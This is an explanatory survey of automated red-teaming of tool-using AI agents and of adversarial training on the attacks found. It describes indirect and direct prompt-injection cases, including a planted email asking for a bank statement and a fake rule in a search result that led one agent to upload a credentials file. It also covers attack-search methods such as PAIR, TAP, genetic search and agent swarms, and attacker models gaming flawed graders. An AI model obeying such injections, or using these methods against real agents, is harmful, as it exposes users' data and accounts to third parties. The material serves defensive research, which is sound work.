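# Automated red-teaming of tool-using AI agents as a source of adversarial training data

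## Attacks on tool-using agents and the idea of training on them

Automated red-teaming is the use of software, usually another language model, to search for inputs that make an AI system do harm. Researchers first tried it on chatbots, and developers now also apply it to agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling tools such as an email client or a web browser and reading the results until a task is done. Developers can then fine-tune the agent on the attacks that worked in testing so that it learns to resist them, which is called adversarial training. In computer security, combining attack (red) with defence (blue) is known as purple-teaming.

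### The agent loop

The developer of an email assistant, for example, writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before anything else. A user then asks the assistant to summarise today's mail and put any meetings in the calendar. The model replies with an action, which consists of some text and usually one or more tool calls. The first call opens the inbox. The software around the model runs the call and adds the result, the text of five emails, to the model's input. The model reads all of it and chooses its next action. The loop ends when an action contains no tool call.

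He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a paper on red-teaming and hardening agents, write the agent's input at step $t$ as

$$H_t = (s,\; t_u,\; a_{1:t-1},\; o_{1:t-1}),$$

where $s$ is the system prompt, $t_u$ the user's task, and $a$ and $o$ the earlier actions and tool results. The developer wrote $s$ and the user wrote $t_u$. Anybody at all may have written parts of $o$.

Suppose one of the five emails comes from a stranger and contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statement to an outside address. The model receives this instruction in the same stream of text as the user's request. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The agent may therefore do what the email says. The email also stays in $H_t$ for the rest of the task, so an agent that ignores it at one step can still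 act on it at a later one.

Such attacks have happened outside the laboratory. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which an attacker opened a GitHub issue with a specially written title. A coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code.

### Who controls the input

The stranger's email is an indirect prompt injection, an attack on the user in which a third party hides instructions in data that the agent reads. The text the attacker plants is called the injection string.

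In a direct prompt injection, the attack arrives in the user's own message. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) defines it as an attempt by the user to override higher-priority instructions from the system or developer. For example, if the system prompt forbids the assistant to disclose colleagues' private addresses, a user message written to cancel that rule is a direct injection.

A user can also ask for something harmful without overriding any developer's rule, for instance by telling the assistant to write and send fraudulent invoices. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly malicious multi-step requests of this kind, in categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Users who expect a refusal may disguise the request through rewording, role-play or indirection, which is usually called jailbreaking.

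Papers distinguish direct from indirect attacks in different ways. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls an injection direct if the attacker's instruction is added to the user's prompt, and indirect if it is added to a tool result. The attacker in a direct injection may be someone other than the user, such as a dishonest prompt-writing service or someone who intercepts the message. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a "direct threat model" in which the user is the attacker, and it also includes plainly harmful requests. Success rates for "direct" attacks are therefore hard to compare across papers.

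### Why refusal is not always enough

The right response depends on who the attacker is. When the user's own request is harmful, the agent can refuse without losing anything of value. In indirect injection, the user's request is legitimate, and the data needed to fulfil it is next to the attack. He and colleagues capture this with two yes-or-no checks on the finished run, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's. An email assistant that stops work when it reads the stranger's message passes the security check because it forwarded no bank statement, but it fails the user's task because it produced no summary or calendar entries. The agent should ignore the instruction, keep reading the emails, including the rest of that one if it matters, and finish the task.

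Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that an agent that ignores every instruction in tool results will fail at ordinary tasks. For example, a checkout page may tell the buyer to log in first, and an agent that disregards the page cannot complete the purchase. By their count, only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most widely used benchmark, require the agent to change its plan based on what it reads, so a defence that holds the agent to its first plan looks better there than it would in use. When they tested existing defences on tasks that do contain helpful instructions, some filters that screen tool results reduced task completion almost to zero.

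Chen, Peng and colleagues define the problem more narrowly. They assume that someone has already told the agent which inputs to trust, and they exclude cases where the agent should follow an instruction in untrusted data. This makes the training target clear, because the correct answer is whatever the agent would have done without the injection. But a model can fully meet their definition and still get stuck at a checkout page because it does not follow the page's instructions.

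### Measuring attacks and defences

Three rates recur throughout this field, with definitions that go back largely to Debenedetti and colleagues.

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
- Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent still completes the user's task.

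Utility under attack has two definitions. Debenedetti and colleagues count a case only if the agent finishes the user's task without any adversarial side effects, while He and colleagues count every case in which the agent finishes the task. If an agent finishes the task in 70 of 100 attacked cases, but also sends off the bank statement in 20 of those 70, its utility under attack is 50 per cent on the stricter definition and 70 per cent on the looser one.

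ASR means little without the other two metrics, because an agent that does nothing has an ASR of zero. Weak agents can also look safe. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they suggest that less capable ones often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection got them to attempt it.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, at least one of $k$ tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. A 1 per cent chance per try becomes about 63 per cent over a hundred tries. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better than the formula predicts. Careful papers therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets. Chen, Peng and colleagues, for example, write ASR@800 for the success rate of an attacker with 800 attempts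 per task.

Learning from failures also separates adaptive attacks from static ones. In a static attack, the tester inserts a pre-written text once. An adaptive attack queries the agent, looks at what it did, revises the text and tries again. In machine learning, "adaptive" can also mean that the attacker knows which defence is in place, so He and colleagues coin separate terms for the two meanings. Debenedetti and colleagues thought static tests were a poor measure of robustness, since it is very easy to build a defence that stops one specific attack and little else.

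### The benchmarks

Four test suites supply most of the environments in which researchers run these attacks.

- AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in a simulated workspace, a Slack-style chat, a travel agency and a bank. Pairing them with attacker goals gave 629 attacked cases in the first version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number at over 900, so results from different years may rest on different cases.
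- AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and 560 attacked cases. Its tasks take 7.1 steps on average, against 3.5 for AgentDojo.
- Agent Security Bench covers ten scenarios with over 400 tools, and adds attacks on the agent's memory and system prompt to the two kinds of injection. By Li and colleagues' count its tasks take a single step.
- DTaP-Bench, the test set of the DecodingTrust platform, has 6,682 tasks in 14 domains, 3,876 of them attacks, and runs in copies of services such as Gmail and PayPal.

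DTaP-Bench is the most recent broad benchmark of the four. Chen, Liu and colleagues prepared an attack for each malicious goal in advance, using a stand-in agent, and then ran those attacks on current products. Google's agent kit was the most vulnerable to indirect attacks, with an attack success rate of 55.7 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Code, the most robust agent tested, still had a rate above 25 per cent. The tests did not include attackers who adapt to the product they are attacking.

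### Finding attacks and training on them

In the basic procedure, the developer tests the agent before release in a sandbox of simulated tools. The developer first pairs user tasks with attacker goals. An attacker model, which is a language model prompted or trained to write attacks, then writes an injection string for a pair. The sandbox inserts the string into a tool result, the agent under attack (the defender) runs, and a check determines whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The developer keeps every successful attack and then trains the defender on them.

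He and colleagues define the collection as a set. In simplified notation it is

$$D = \{(t_u, g, x) \mid A(t_u, g, x) = 1\}.$$

Here $t_u$ is the user's task, $g$ the attacker's goal and $x$ the injection string. $A$ is 1 if the agent carried out $g$ while working on $t_u$ with $x$ planted in its data, and 0 otherwise. For the email assistant, one member of the set would be the request for a summary, the goal of obtaining the bank statement, and the exact wording of the stranger's email.

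The condition after the bar is the only test for membership. Two emails that meet it both enter the set, even if they use the same trick in slightly different words. A task pair that the attacker model never succeeded on contributes no examples, whether the agent is robust there or the attacker did not find the right approach.

A developer who trains an attacker model to generate adversarial training data collects successful attacks from its entire training run, including crude early ones. A developer who only wanted to measure the agent's weakness could discard all the attacks it produced during training and test the agent with the finished attacker.

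During sandbox training, the developer also knows which tool result contains the injection, the injection's text and the attacker's goal, and can work out from these what the agent should have done. These labels are not available after release, so the deployed agent must have learned something general enough to apply to an email it has never seen.

### Where the idea came from

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions that might make a 280-billion-parameter chatbot reply offensively, and a trained classifier to flag the offensive replies. Earlier work had relied on people to write the questions, which was expensive and limited their number and variety. Half a million questions generated from a simple prompt produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7 per cent. Using reinforcement learning to train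 the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies raised the rate above 40 per cent in the most aggressive setting, but the questions became repetitive, with 78 per cent of them containing the word "invisible".

The paper does not include the training step. Its closing discussion suggests that developers could fix the failures before release, and it proposes training the two models jointly as future work.

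Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, trained an attacker model and a target chat model against each other in rounds, starting with about 2,400 hand-written prompts, 1,700 of them for training. They added prompts that drew unsafe answers to the attacker's training data for the next round, and trained the target on those of its own answers that scored high enough on both safety and helpfulness. After four rounds, the rate of unsafe answers had fallen by up to 84.7 per cent, while helpfulness on ordinary prompts remained stable. The target began with little safety training, which left a lot of room for improvement, and it only had to answer well in conversation, with no tools to use or third-party data to read.

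Early training against prompt injection used no attacker model. *StruQ* (2024) separates the trusted prompt from the data in the model's input and fine-tunes the model to follow only the prompt. *SecAlign* (2024) trains the model to prefer answering the real instruction over answering one planted in the data. Its attacks follow fixed templates. About 90 per cent add a second instruction to the data, and the other 10 per cent first imitate a completed answer. Joining strings produces the whole dataset, without human labour.

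StruQ and SecAlign both reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to near zero, according to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper about breaking such defences. It also reports that SecAlign almost completely resisted one strong automated search method. *StruQ* reports only an improvement against such automated attacks.

### Why templates and human attacks seemed too few

One reason to automate the writing of attacks is that doing it by hand takes a lot of labor. Ge and colleagues say it usually takes dozens to hundreds of annotators, who write prompts and answers over several rounds. Hand-crafting also does not scale to the range of tasks an agent performs, according to He and colleagues. Templates take little effort, but they add no variety beyond their own forms, so two templates give only two kinds of attack even when they are used to generate a million examples.

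Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI make the other argument, that attacks from human testers, prompted models and real-world use come in datasets of limited size, and that models quickly overfit to the patterns in them while remaining vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Meta-SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign trained on a static template, fits that description. Its reported attack success rate was in single digits for static attacks, but later adaptive attacks exceeded 95 per cent. Chen, Peng and colleagues attribute this partly to the weak training attacks and partly to the training objective, which kept the model close to its undefended original, a problem that better attacks would not have fixed.

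## Building poisoned environments and checking attacks

To collect successful attacks in bulk, a developer needs many tasks in which an agent reads something an outsider could have written. Wallace and colleagues made them by converting tasks that OpenAI already uses to train its models' ordinary skills. Those tasks already include a user's request, working tools and files, so the developer only has to add an attacker. The attacks then cover the same range of work as the agent's normal training, and each new kind of work can become a new attack environment.

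### From an ordinary task to a graded attack

The conversion has six steps.

1. The system picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks an insertion point, usually a tool call that brings in outside text. It also picks a goal for the attacker that the available tools make possible, such as sending an API key to an outside server.
3. The attacker model writes text for that point. It can test drafts on the defender, but only the final version counts.
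4. Automatic checks reject the attack, with a reward of zero, if it breaks the rules on what an attacker may change.
5. The system places an accepted attack at the insertion point and resumes the defender from there.
6. It then checks whether the attacker achieved its goal and, separately, whether the defender completed the user's task.

Because the defender resumes at the insertion point, it always reads the attack. An agent in real use might never open the poisoned page, so a success rate measured this way applies only to agents that have already reached the attacker's text.

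In one published example, a user asks how much a certain kind of Apple receivable changed between September 2006 and September 2007, and the defender searches a set of documents for the answer. GPT-Red, the attacker model that OpenAI trained, inserts text into the search result to try to steal the user's cloud credentials. The text consists of a passage that imitates a system rule about answering such questions and then a line that imitates the defender's reasoning. Under the false rule, the defender has to upload the credentials file to answer the question.

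GPT-5.3-codex uploaded the file and then told the user that receivables had risen by $0.8 billion. GPT-5.6 gave the same figure without uploading anything. A grader that read only the answers could not have told the runs apart. Checking the tool calls as well shows that GPT-5.3-codex's run was both a successful attack and a completed task.

### What the attacker may change and see

GPT-Red is allowed to change one tool result or a small set of ordinary files, and the exact insertion point depends on the environment. It is not allowed to change anything the agent has good reason to obey, such as AGENTS.md, a file where users leave standing instructions for a coding agent.

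| Environment | What the defender does | What the attacker may edit |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing | Answers from a quick search or a long research session | The text of one website |
| Connectors | Reads services such as Gmail and Google Calendar | One tool result, such as an email body or a calendar description |
| Function calling | Calls functions that a developer has defined | The output of one call that returns outside content |
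| Coding | Works on local files and remote repositories | Selected local files, or one tool result |
| Screenshots | Operates a computer from pictures of its screen | A region of a web page fixed in advance, such as a banner or comment block |
| Images in results | Reads search results and documents that contain pictures | One image, either added or substituted |

In the two visual environments, the attacker model uses an image generator and must submit a finished picture. If it replaces an existing image, the new one must keep the facts and figures the defender needs to complete the user's task. In one case GPT-Red, which had less training on images than on text, produced a convincing coffee-shop receipt with a false web address printed on it.

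Direct injection has its own environments, in which a system or developer message sets rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN or always answering in a fixed data format. The attacker model then writes one lower-priority message that tries to make the defender break a rule.

Rules about insertion points must be enforced because training rewards the attacker model for any attack that succeeds. It could learn, for example, to forge the search tool's format, which someone writing a web page cannot do, and the defender would then train against a threat that does not exist. Wallace and colleagues therefore have programs and language models inspect each attack. In some environments, the text must fit the tool's usual output format or stay under a length limit. They report that they evaluated these checks and found them highly effective, but they give no error rate.

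The attacker model usually also sees the user's latest message and the original content of the place it will edit. After a test query, it sometimes sees the defender's whole run and the probabilities the defender assigned to each piece of its output. Few real attackers know this much. In the Apple example, the false rule applied specifically to questions about a change between two dates. Someone planting a document would have had to guess that the user would ask such a question.

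*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that generates attacks for the AgentDojo and AgentDyn environments, gives its attacker much less information and control than GPT-Red does. The attacker does not know the user's request, cannot alter the text around the injection, and learns only how often an injection string worked. AutoDojo scores each string on several user tasks that read from the same place, so tailoring a string to one request gains little. GPT-Red should produce stronger attacks to train on because its attacker sees more, but AutoDojo's limits give a better idea of what an outsider could do.

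Where an injection is placed also affects what a defender learns. One AgentDojo environment contains the website of a fictional woman, Dora, with the injection in the site's main text. Li and colleagues object that Dora has no reason to attack her own visitors, and that her instructions cannot be distinguished from an intruder's. In AgentDyn, they allow web page injections only in an advertisement banner, since many sites sell that space to anyone. A defender trained on main-text attacks might learn to distrust a site owner's genuine instructions, including login prompts it needs to follow.

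### Simulated websites

Converting existing tasks requires many of them and the software to run them. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) avoids building websites by using a world model, here a language model that predicts the next web page from the current page and the agent's action. A task consists only of a goal and a first page, written as a text outline. The agent clicks or types, the world model writes the next page, and the run ends with the agent's final message or after 12 actions.

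Once per run, after the first page, the attacker may ask the world model for a notice with certain content. The world model then writes the next page with that notice in it. Because it learned from real websites, it tends to produce only what a real page might contain, and it softens or ignores implausible requests such as removing the site altogether. This partly substitutes for GPT-Red's validity checks, but is less predictable. When the hosted model Kimi-K3 played the attacker in tests, the requested injection appeared in only 72.3 to 80.9 per cent of episodes. The world model can also drop a button that the user's task needs, and Hashmi and colleagues do not check that the task is still possible after an injection.

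Simulation gives broader coverage because a model can invent new tasks and pages during training without anyone programming a site for them. It still takes a fair amount of computing. One recorded round of the first training stage, which involves no attacks, used 41.54 GPU-hours. The simulated pages are also less faithful than real software, as the grading results below show.

### Recorded runs with inserted attacks

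Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, build their attacked runs from recordings of agents that completed tasks correctly, so they need neither a simulator nor live tools. The recorded agents used real tool servers, which are bundles of related tools that an agent can connect to. They chose 402 user tasks on five servers, covering hotel booking, email, the Windows command line, downloading web pages and a Minecraft wiki.

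For each server, they gave an expert model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the list of tools. The model wrote malicious instructions of at most 60 words and paired each with the exact tool call the attacker wants. This produced 38 attacker goals, all achievable with the available tools. To make an injection string, they put an opening phrase from a pool of 750 templates (20 from StruQ and 730 from the TaskTracker collection) before the instruction. They then gave each tool result in the recordings a one-in-two chance of receiving an injection at a random position, and about 38 per cent of tool results received one. They also inserted 285 ordinary requests from other recordings so that the planted text was not always openly malicious. The final set has 3,698 runs, about nine per user task.

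In one recording, the user wants to save an article and confirm that it appears in the list of downloads. The injection, at the end of that list, tells the agent to create a folder where the system administrator's login keys are kept. The right next step is still to tell the user that the download worked, so the original recording already contains the correct answer. Wang and colleagues also sampled three replies from an agent that had not yet received this training. One made the forbidden tool call, another asked the user whether to make it, and the third described the instruction as a requirement that still had to be handled.

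This is an easy way to produce attacked runs with known correct answers, and the tool results come from real services. But the recording is fixed, so if the agent obeys the injection, there is no way to see what would have happened next. The attacks do not adapt to the agent either, because the expert model writes them from the tool list alone. Random placement can also put injected text where an outsider would struggle to write. In the example, the injection sits in a list of the user's own downloads, which an outsider could change only indirectly, such as by choosing the name of a file.

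### Hand-made task pairs

Li and colleagues designed AgentDyn's user tasks by hand, along with 28 attacker goals. They pair every user task with every goal in the same suite, which produces 560 attacked cases from a modest amount of writing but repeats the same goals many times.

The manual work allowed details that less labor-intensive methods don't guarantee. Web pages appear as HTML instead of plain text, and emails from GitHub come from its real address, so the agent can use what it knows about trustworthy senders. Every user task includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to follow. The attacker goals avoid personal details about the user, because a real attacker would usually write for many victims at once. They are also simple enough that an agent should be able to complete them, which reduces the risk of mistaking an incapable agent for a safe one.

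AgentDyn's weakness is its attack text, a single fixed template that labels the malicious instruction as important. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are relatively weak against the newest models. A developer can replace the wording and keep the environment, as Ma and colleagues did. AgentDyn is also a test set, so a developer who trained on its 560 cases could no longer use them to measure robustness.

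The choice of user tasks affects how many attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user spells out. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and the agent had to find out what to do from the content it read. They succeeded far less often when the user named the action, even if the agent had to look up the details. A training set of precise requests would therefore yield fewer successful attacks and miss the situations in which agents are weakest.

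### Grading by program

The simplest grader is a program that checks whether a particular event occurred. *SecPO*, by Chen and colleagues, reports that AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if the agent calls the malicious tool. Wang and colleagues pair each goal with an exact tool call, which would allow the same kind of check. Such a check takes almost no compute and always gives the same result on the same run.

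A program that searches only for the forbidden tool call also misses other forms of harm. In the download example, it would pass an agent that asked the user for permission to make the call. Wang and colleagues count that reply as following the injection, since the agent presents the attacker's instruction to the user as a legitimate request.

Some attacks involve no suspicious tool call. In one DTaP-Bench case, the agent has to diagnose a patient, and the injection is meant to make it give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. A program can compare the agent's answer with the reference diagnosis, but a weak agent may get the diagnosis wrong even without the injection.

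Hashmi and colleagues deal with this problem by using clean runs as a control. They first let the agent attempt the task several times without an attack and save each run. They then replay every run up to the chosen step, add the injection and let the agent continue. The attacker earns credit only for a success flip, in which a run that had ended well now ends badly. Leaving out a penalty for repetitive attacks, the reward is

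$$R = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, b_i\, v_i}{\sum_i c_i},$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if clean run $i$ succeeded, $b_i$ is 1 if its attacked version failed, and $v_i$ is 1 if the injection really appeared on the page. If three of four clean runs succeed and the injection spoils two of those three, the attacker scores two thirds. The fourth run has no effect on the score, because the agent failed it unaided.

A success flip shows only that the agent did not finish the user's task, not that it obeyed the attacker. The injection may have succeeded merely because the world model removed a button. This measure therefore differs from AgentDojo's attack success rate, even though both papers study indirect injection.

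### Grading by judge model

When no simple event marks a successful attack, developers ask a language model to read the run and judge whether the attack succeeded. Chen and colleagues compared such a judge with word matching on SEP, a benchmark of single-turn instructions rather than agent tasks. Each injected instruction in SEP comes with a witness word that should appear in the reply only if the model followed the injection. The official grader searches for that string of letters even inside other words, so if the witness word is "cat", it counts a reply containing "indicate" as a successful attack.

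One replacement for word matching sends each reply to three judge models, for nine queries in total, and counts a success only if all nine verdicts agree. Its developers checked both methods by reading 1,024 outputs from adaptive attacks. Word matching had reported 67 false successes and the nine-query rule none. Neither method missed a real success.

Requiring nine verdicts to agree could easily have caused misses. If each query independently missed 2 per cent of real successes, the combined rule would miss about 17 per cent. The audit found no misses, which suggests that the cases were clear enough for the judges to agree. The result may not carry over to agents, because their runs can contain dozens of tool calls and harm that is harder to recognise than harm in an answer to a short instruction.

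The judge that selected the training data also differs from the audited one. During training, a single model scored each reply from 1 to 10 for progress towards the attacker's goal. The search makes up to 240 attempts on each of 19,157 examples, which requires up to about 4.6 million scores. Nine queries per attempt would raise that to about 41 million.

AdvSim2Real compares grading by a judge model with grading by a program on longer tasks. Hashmi and colleagues ran 150 form-filling tasks without attacks, both in the simulator and in a real browser. The judge graded the simulated runs. In the browser, the program checked that the submitted values were correct, that two protected fields were unchanged, and that the agent had not pressed either of two forbidden buttons. Before training, the agent completed 74.89 per cent of tasks according to the judge and 25.56 per cent according to the program.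 In 51.8 per cent of the paired runs, it succeeded only in the simulator.

The judge explains only part of the gap. The browser rejects badly formed actions that the world model accepts, and the world model can display a value that the agent never entered. But the judge can also accept a wrong calculation, and it reads the same untrusted pages as the agent, so an injection might mislead both. Hashmi and colleagues did not run attacked tasks in the browser, so it is unclear how many of the simulated attacks would work there.

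### Attacks that fool the grader

The grader's verdict determines an attacker model's reward, so the attacker can score well by exploiting either a badly written rule or a weakness in the defender. Wallace and colleagues call some of these attacks edge cases. In one of their direct injection environments, the system prompt bans emojis, symbols and pictograms, and a program checks the reply for them. The attacker model asked for an answer in Chinese, and the program counted the Chinese characters as a violation, although the user's request was harmless and did not override the developer's intention. Wallace and colleagues describe such prompts as common tricks, and one of their training runs produced an attacker that specialised in them.

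Other cases are harder to classify. One system prompt required valid JSON, a data format with nested brackets, and the attacker model asked for an object at least 50 levels deep. The defender is likely to lose count of the brackets and break the rule. Losing count is a real limitation of the model, but it has little to do with resisting manipulation.

When such a case is wrongly labelled as a successful attack in the training data, a defender penalised for its Chinese answer may learn to avoid Chinese, or to refuse harmless requests that resemble the attack. The grader can also miss successful attacks. If it passes an agent that asks the user to approve the attacker's request, the developer loses a useful example, and a training method that rewards passed runs will reinforce that behaviour.

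The more attacks a search tries, the more likely it is to produce a false success. If the grader wrongly reports success in 1 per cent of failed attempts, independently each time, 240 failed attempts have about a 91 per cent chance of producing at least one false success. An attacker model trained on the grader's verdicts can produce false successes at a higher rate, because it learns which kinds of text trigger the grader's errors and generates more text of those kinds.

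The problem also grows as the defender improves. If a fraction $s$ of attacks really succeed and the grader wrongly passes a fraction $f$ of the rest, the share of false successes in the collected data is

$$\frac{f(1-s)}{s+f(1-s)}.$$

When $f$ is 1 per cent, false successes make up about 19 per cent of the data if 4 per cent of attacks work, and about 67 per cent if only 0.5 per cent do. In an extreme case during testing, Wallace and colleagues reran a set of human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, and the grader reported only one success, which human inspection showed was an error.

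Some training designs limit the damage. Chen and colleagues keep the highest-scoring injection for each example whether or not it succeeded, and take the correct answer from the model's response to the same input without the injection. A scoring error can lead them to keep a weaker attack, but it does not change the answer the defender learns to give. In AdvSim2Real, the agent learns from differences in reward between several attempts at the same task. If an injection makes the task impossible and the judge fails every attempt, the agent can learn only to avoid the action the attacker targeted, because failed attempts that avoid it receive a smaller penalty. But if the judge wrongly accepts an attempt, the agent learns to imitate it.

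## Searching for attacks against a fixed agent

Once a developer has an environment and a grader, one way to generate attacks is to prompt an existing language model for an attack, try it on the defender, and show the attacker model the result so that it can write a better one. The weights of both models stay fixed during the search. Information about the defender is stored only in the attacker model's prompt, so the search on the next task starts from scratch unless the developer carries notes over.

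### Rewriting with a judge

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a method for jailbreaking chatbots that many later searches build on. PAIR repeats four steps.

1. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt for a given goal, with a note on how it improves on the last one.
2. The target model answers the prompt.
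3. A judge reads the prompt and the answer and decides whether the attack worked.
4. If it failed, the prompt, answer and score go back to the attacker model, which writes the next candidate.

The attacker model keeps the full history of its attempts, but each candidate reaches the target in a new conversation. In a search for prompt injections, the attacker model might start with a stranger's email containing a plain request for the bank statement. If the assistant only summarises the email, the attacker model receives that summary and can rewrite the request to look like part of the user's task.

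The search stops when the judge labels an attack a success, so the judge's errors affect the search's results. Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 100 prompts and answers that three experts had labelled. GPT-4's labels matched the experts' most often, in 88 per cent of cases, but it labelled 16 per cent of the failed attacks as successes. They chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, which made that error only 7 per cent of the time but missed 47 per cent of the real successes. With such a judge, a search often continues after finding an attack that works, which wastes queries, but the attacks it returns are more likely to be real successes.

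PAIR ran 30 of these conversations in parallel, each up to three rounds long, for at most 90 queries per goal. Against the chatbots of the time, it succeeded on 48 per cent of goals with GPT-4 and 73 per cent with Gemini Pro, and successful searches took about 24 queries on average. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an older method that uses a model's gradients to swap tokens in a string one at a time, used about 256,000 queries per goal and needed access to the model's weights.

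### Branching and pruning

A search confined to a single conversation can get stuck on a poor idea. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which lets the search branch. TAP takes the following steps at each level of the tree.

1. The attacker model writes several variations of every attack it has kept.
2. An evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work, before the target sees them.
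3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers.
4. If no attack has succeeded, the highest-scoring ones go on to the next level.

PAIR corresponds to a single chain in this tree, without pruning. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84 per cent of harmful requests, and removing branching cut this to 48 per cent. Removing pruning instead kept the success rate within 12 per cent of the full method but nearly doubled the number of queries. Most of TAP's extra success over PAIR therefore came from branching, while pruning mainly reduced the number of queries.

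The early discard in step 2 seems less useful against agents. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which adapts TAP to AgentDojo, reports that the discard was ineffective for prompt injection and leaves it out. Its search starts from three attacks, writes three variations of each, keeps up to eight per level and stops after five levels. It tries at most about 105 injections, 9 at the first level and 24 at each of the other four. He et al. list the same tree settings but a budget of 250 attempts per task pair, so matching tree settings are not enough to make two TAP results comparable.

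### Genetic search over a grid

Genetic search keeps a population of attacks. In each generation the attacker model rewrites or combines existing attacks, the defender runs on the new ones, and a judge's scores determine which survive. If only the top scorers survived, the population would soon consist of variants of the same few attacks.

The version that He and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use against agents counters this with MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates into a grid by their features and keeps the best one in each cell. If the grid sorted injections by length and tone, the search would keep the best long, polite injection even if it only half worked and short, stern ones scored higher. A later rewrite of it might then succeed. Chen and colleagues' version also has islands, separate populations that evolve side by side.

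He and colleagues run 31 generations of 8 candidates, or 248 attempts per task pair. Each attempt runs the whole agent. At AgentDojo's average of 3.5 steps per task, one pair takes nearly 900 agent steps, in addition to the attacker model writing the candidates and the judge evaluating all 248 attempts. A test on 40 pairs takes up to 9,920 runs.

Chen and colleagues allow 800 attempts per task. On AgentDojo, their attacker model is Gemini 2.5 Pro, while He and colleagues use a model with 4 billion parameters. Both papers call their method genetic search, but the version Chen and colleagues use is probably a much harder test.

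### Fuzzers and teams of agents

Fuzzing comes from software testing. A fuzzer feeds many altered inputs to a program and keeps the promising ones for further alteration. AgentVigil is a fuzzer for agents. According to Ma and colleagues, it searches over injection templates with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that records how often it has tried each branch and how well the branch did. A common rule in such searches is to pick the branch with the highest value of

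$$\bar r_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the branch's average success so far, $n_i$ the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ the total number of tries, and $c$ a constant that sets how much to explore. With $c = 1$, a template that worked in 10 of 20 tries scores 0.89, and one that failed in both of its 2 tries scores 1.24. The search goes back to the second one, since two failures are weak evidence that it is useless.

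In AutoDojo, a language model reads a leaderboard of past injections and their scores, diagnoses why they did well or badly and what kind of defence is probably active, and then writes one new injection. If recent attempts have stopped improving, the procedure forces a change of strategy. Ma and colleagues compare this to an evolutionary search that needs only a small budget, because each rewrite is based on a diagnosis instead of a random mutation. PIGuard, a filter that had blocked all the static attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, let 28 per cent of AutoDojo's attacks succeed.

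In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) split the search among 16 agents in eight teams of two. Each agent can test 20 injections per scenario, so the swarm makes at most 320 attempts. The agents can look up the best injections from their own team and from all teams. They also post notes to a team whiteboard, and other teams can read a summary of it. Each team starts with a strategy from a database, given as a description with examples of attacks that worked before. Its agents may depart from that strategy.

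An attempt earns 0.4 points if the defender calls the tool the attacker wants, and up to 0.6 more for the right arguments. An injection that triggers the right tool with the wrong arguments therefore scores higher than one that has no effect, and the agents can build on it. A yes-or-no grader would score both as failures.

The strategy database lets attacking agents reuse strategies from earlier scenarios. When a successful attack matches no stored strategy, a language model writes a new entry for it. Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 150 attempts per scenario. Attacking agents running on that same model succeeded in 9 per cent of scenarios when the database stayed empty and in 39 per cent when successful attacks could add to it. With the newer Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the same change raised the rate from 65 to 95 per cent. Argon also found attacks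 on itself in 34 per cent of scenarios when given all 320 attempts. A developer who wanted training data would have to weigh the higher success rate against repetition, because agents that start from past successes are likely to produce similar attacks.

### Sequential or independent attempts

All these methods assume that an attacker does better if it can see its earlier failures. Wallace and colleagues tested this by giving a frozen attacker model a tool for querying the defender. The attacker saves a draft in a file, sends it to the defender, reads the defender's run and comments from judge models, and edits the file before the next query. It can also write code that fills in templates or combines strategies. For comparison, they spent the same number of queries on independent attempts (best-of-N).

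The test cases were conversations in which the attacker used direct injection against a rule that the system or developer had set. A case counted as broken if any attempt worked. More queries helped both attackers, but the sequential attacker did better with the same number of queries, and its lead was largest when that number was high. These conversations are simpler than agent tasks with many tool calls, so the best way to use a query budget may be different for those tasks.

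Other results favour starting afresh. Chao and colleagues found that many short conversations generally worked well, so they ran 30 conversations of three rounds each. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that four independent searches compromised substantially more tasks than one, and suggests that new starts may be a better use of compute than refining a single injection. These results are compatible with those favouring refinement if some refinement helps but any one line of it can get stuck. Even in PAIR's short conversations, each round builds on the last, and today's attacker models can probably make better use of a long history than those of 2023.

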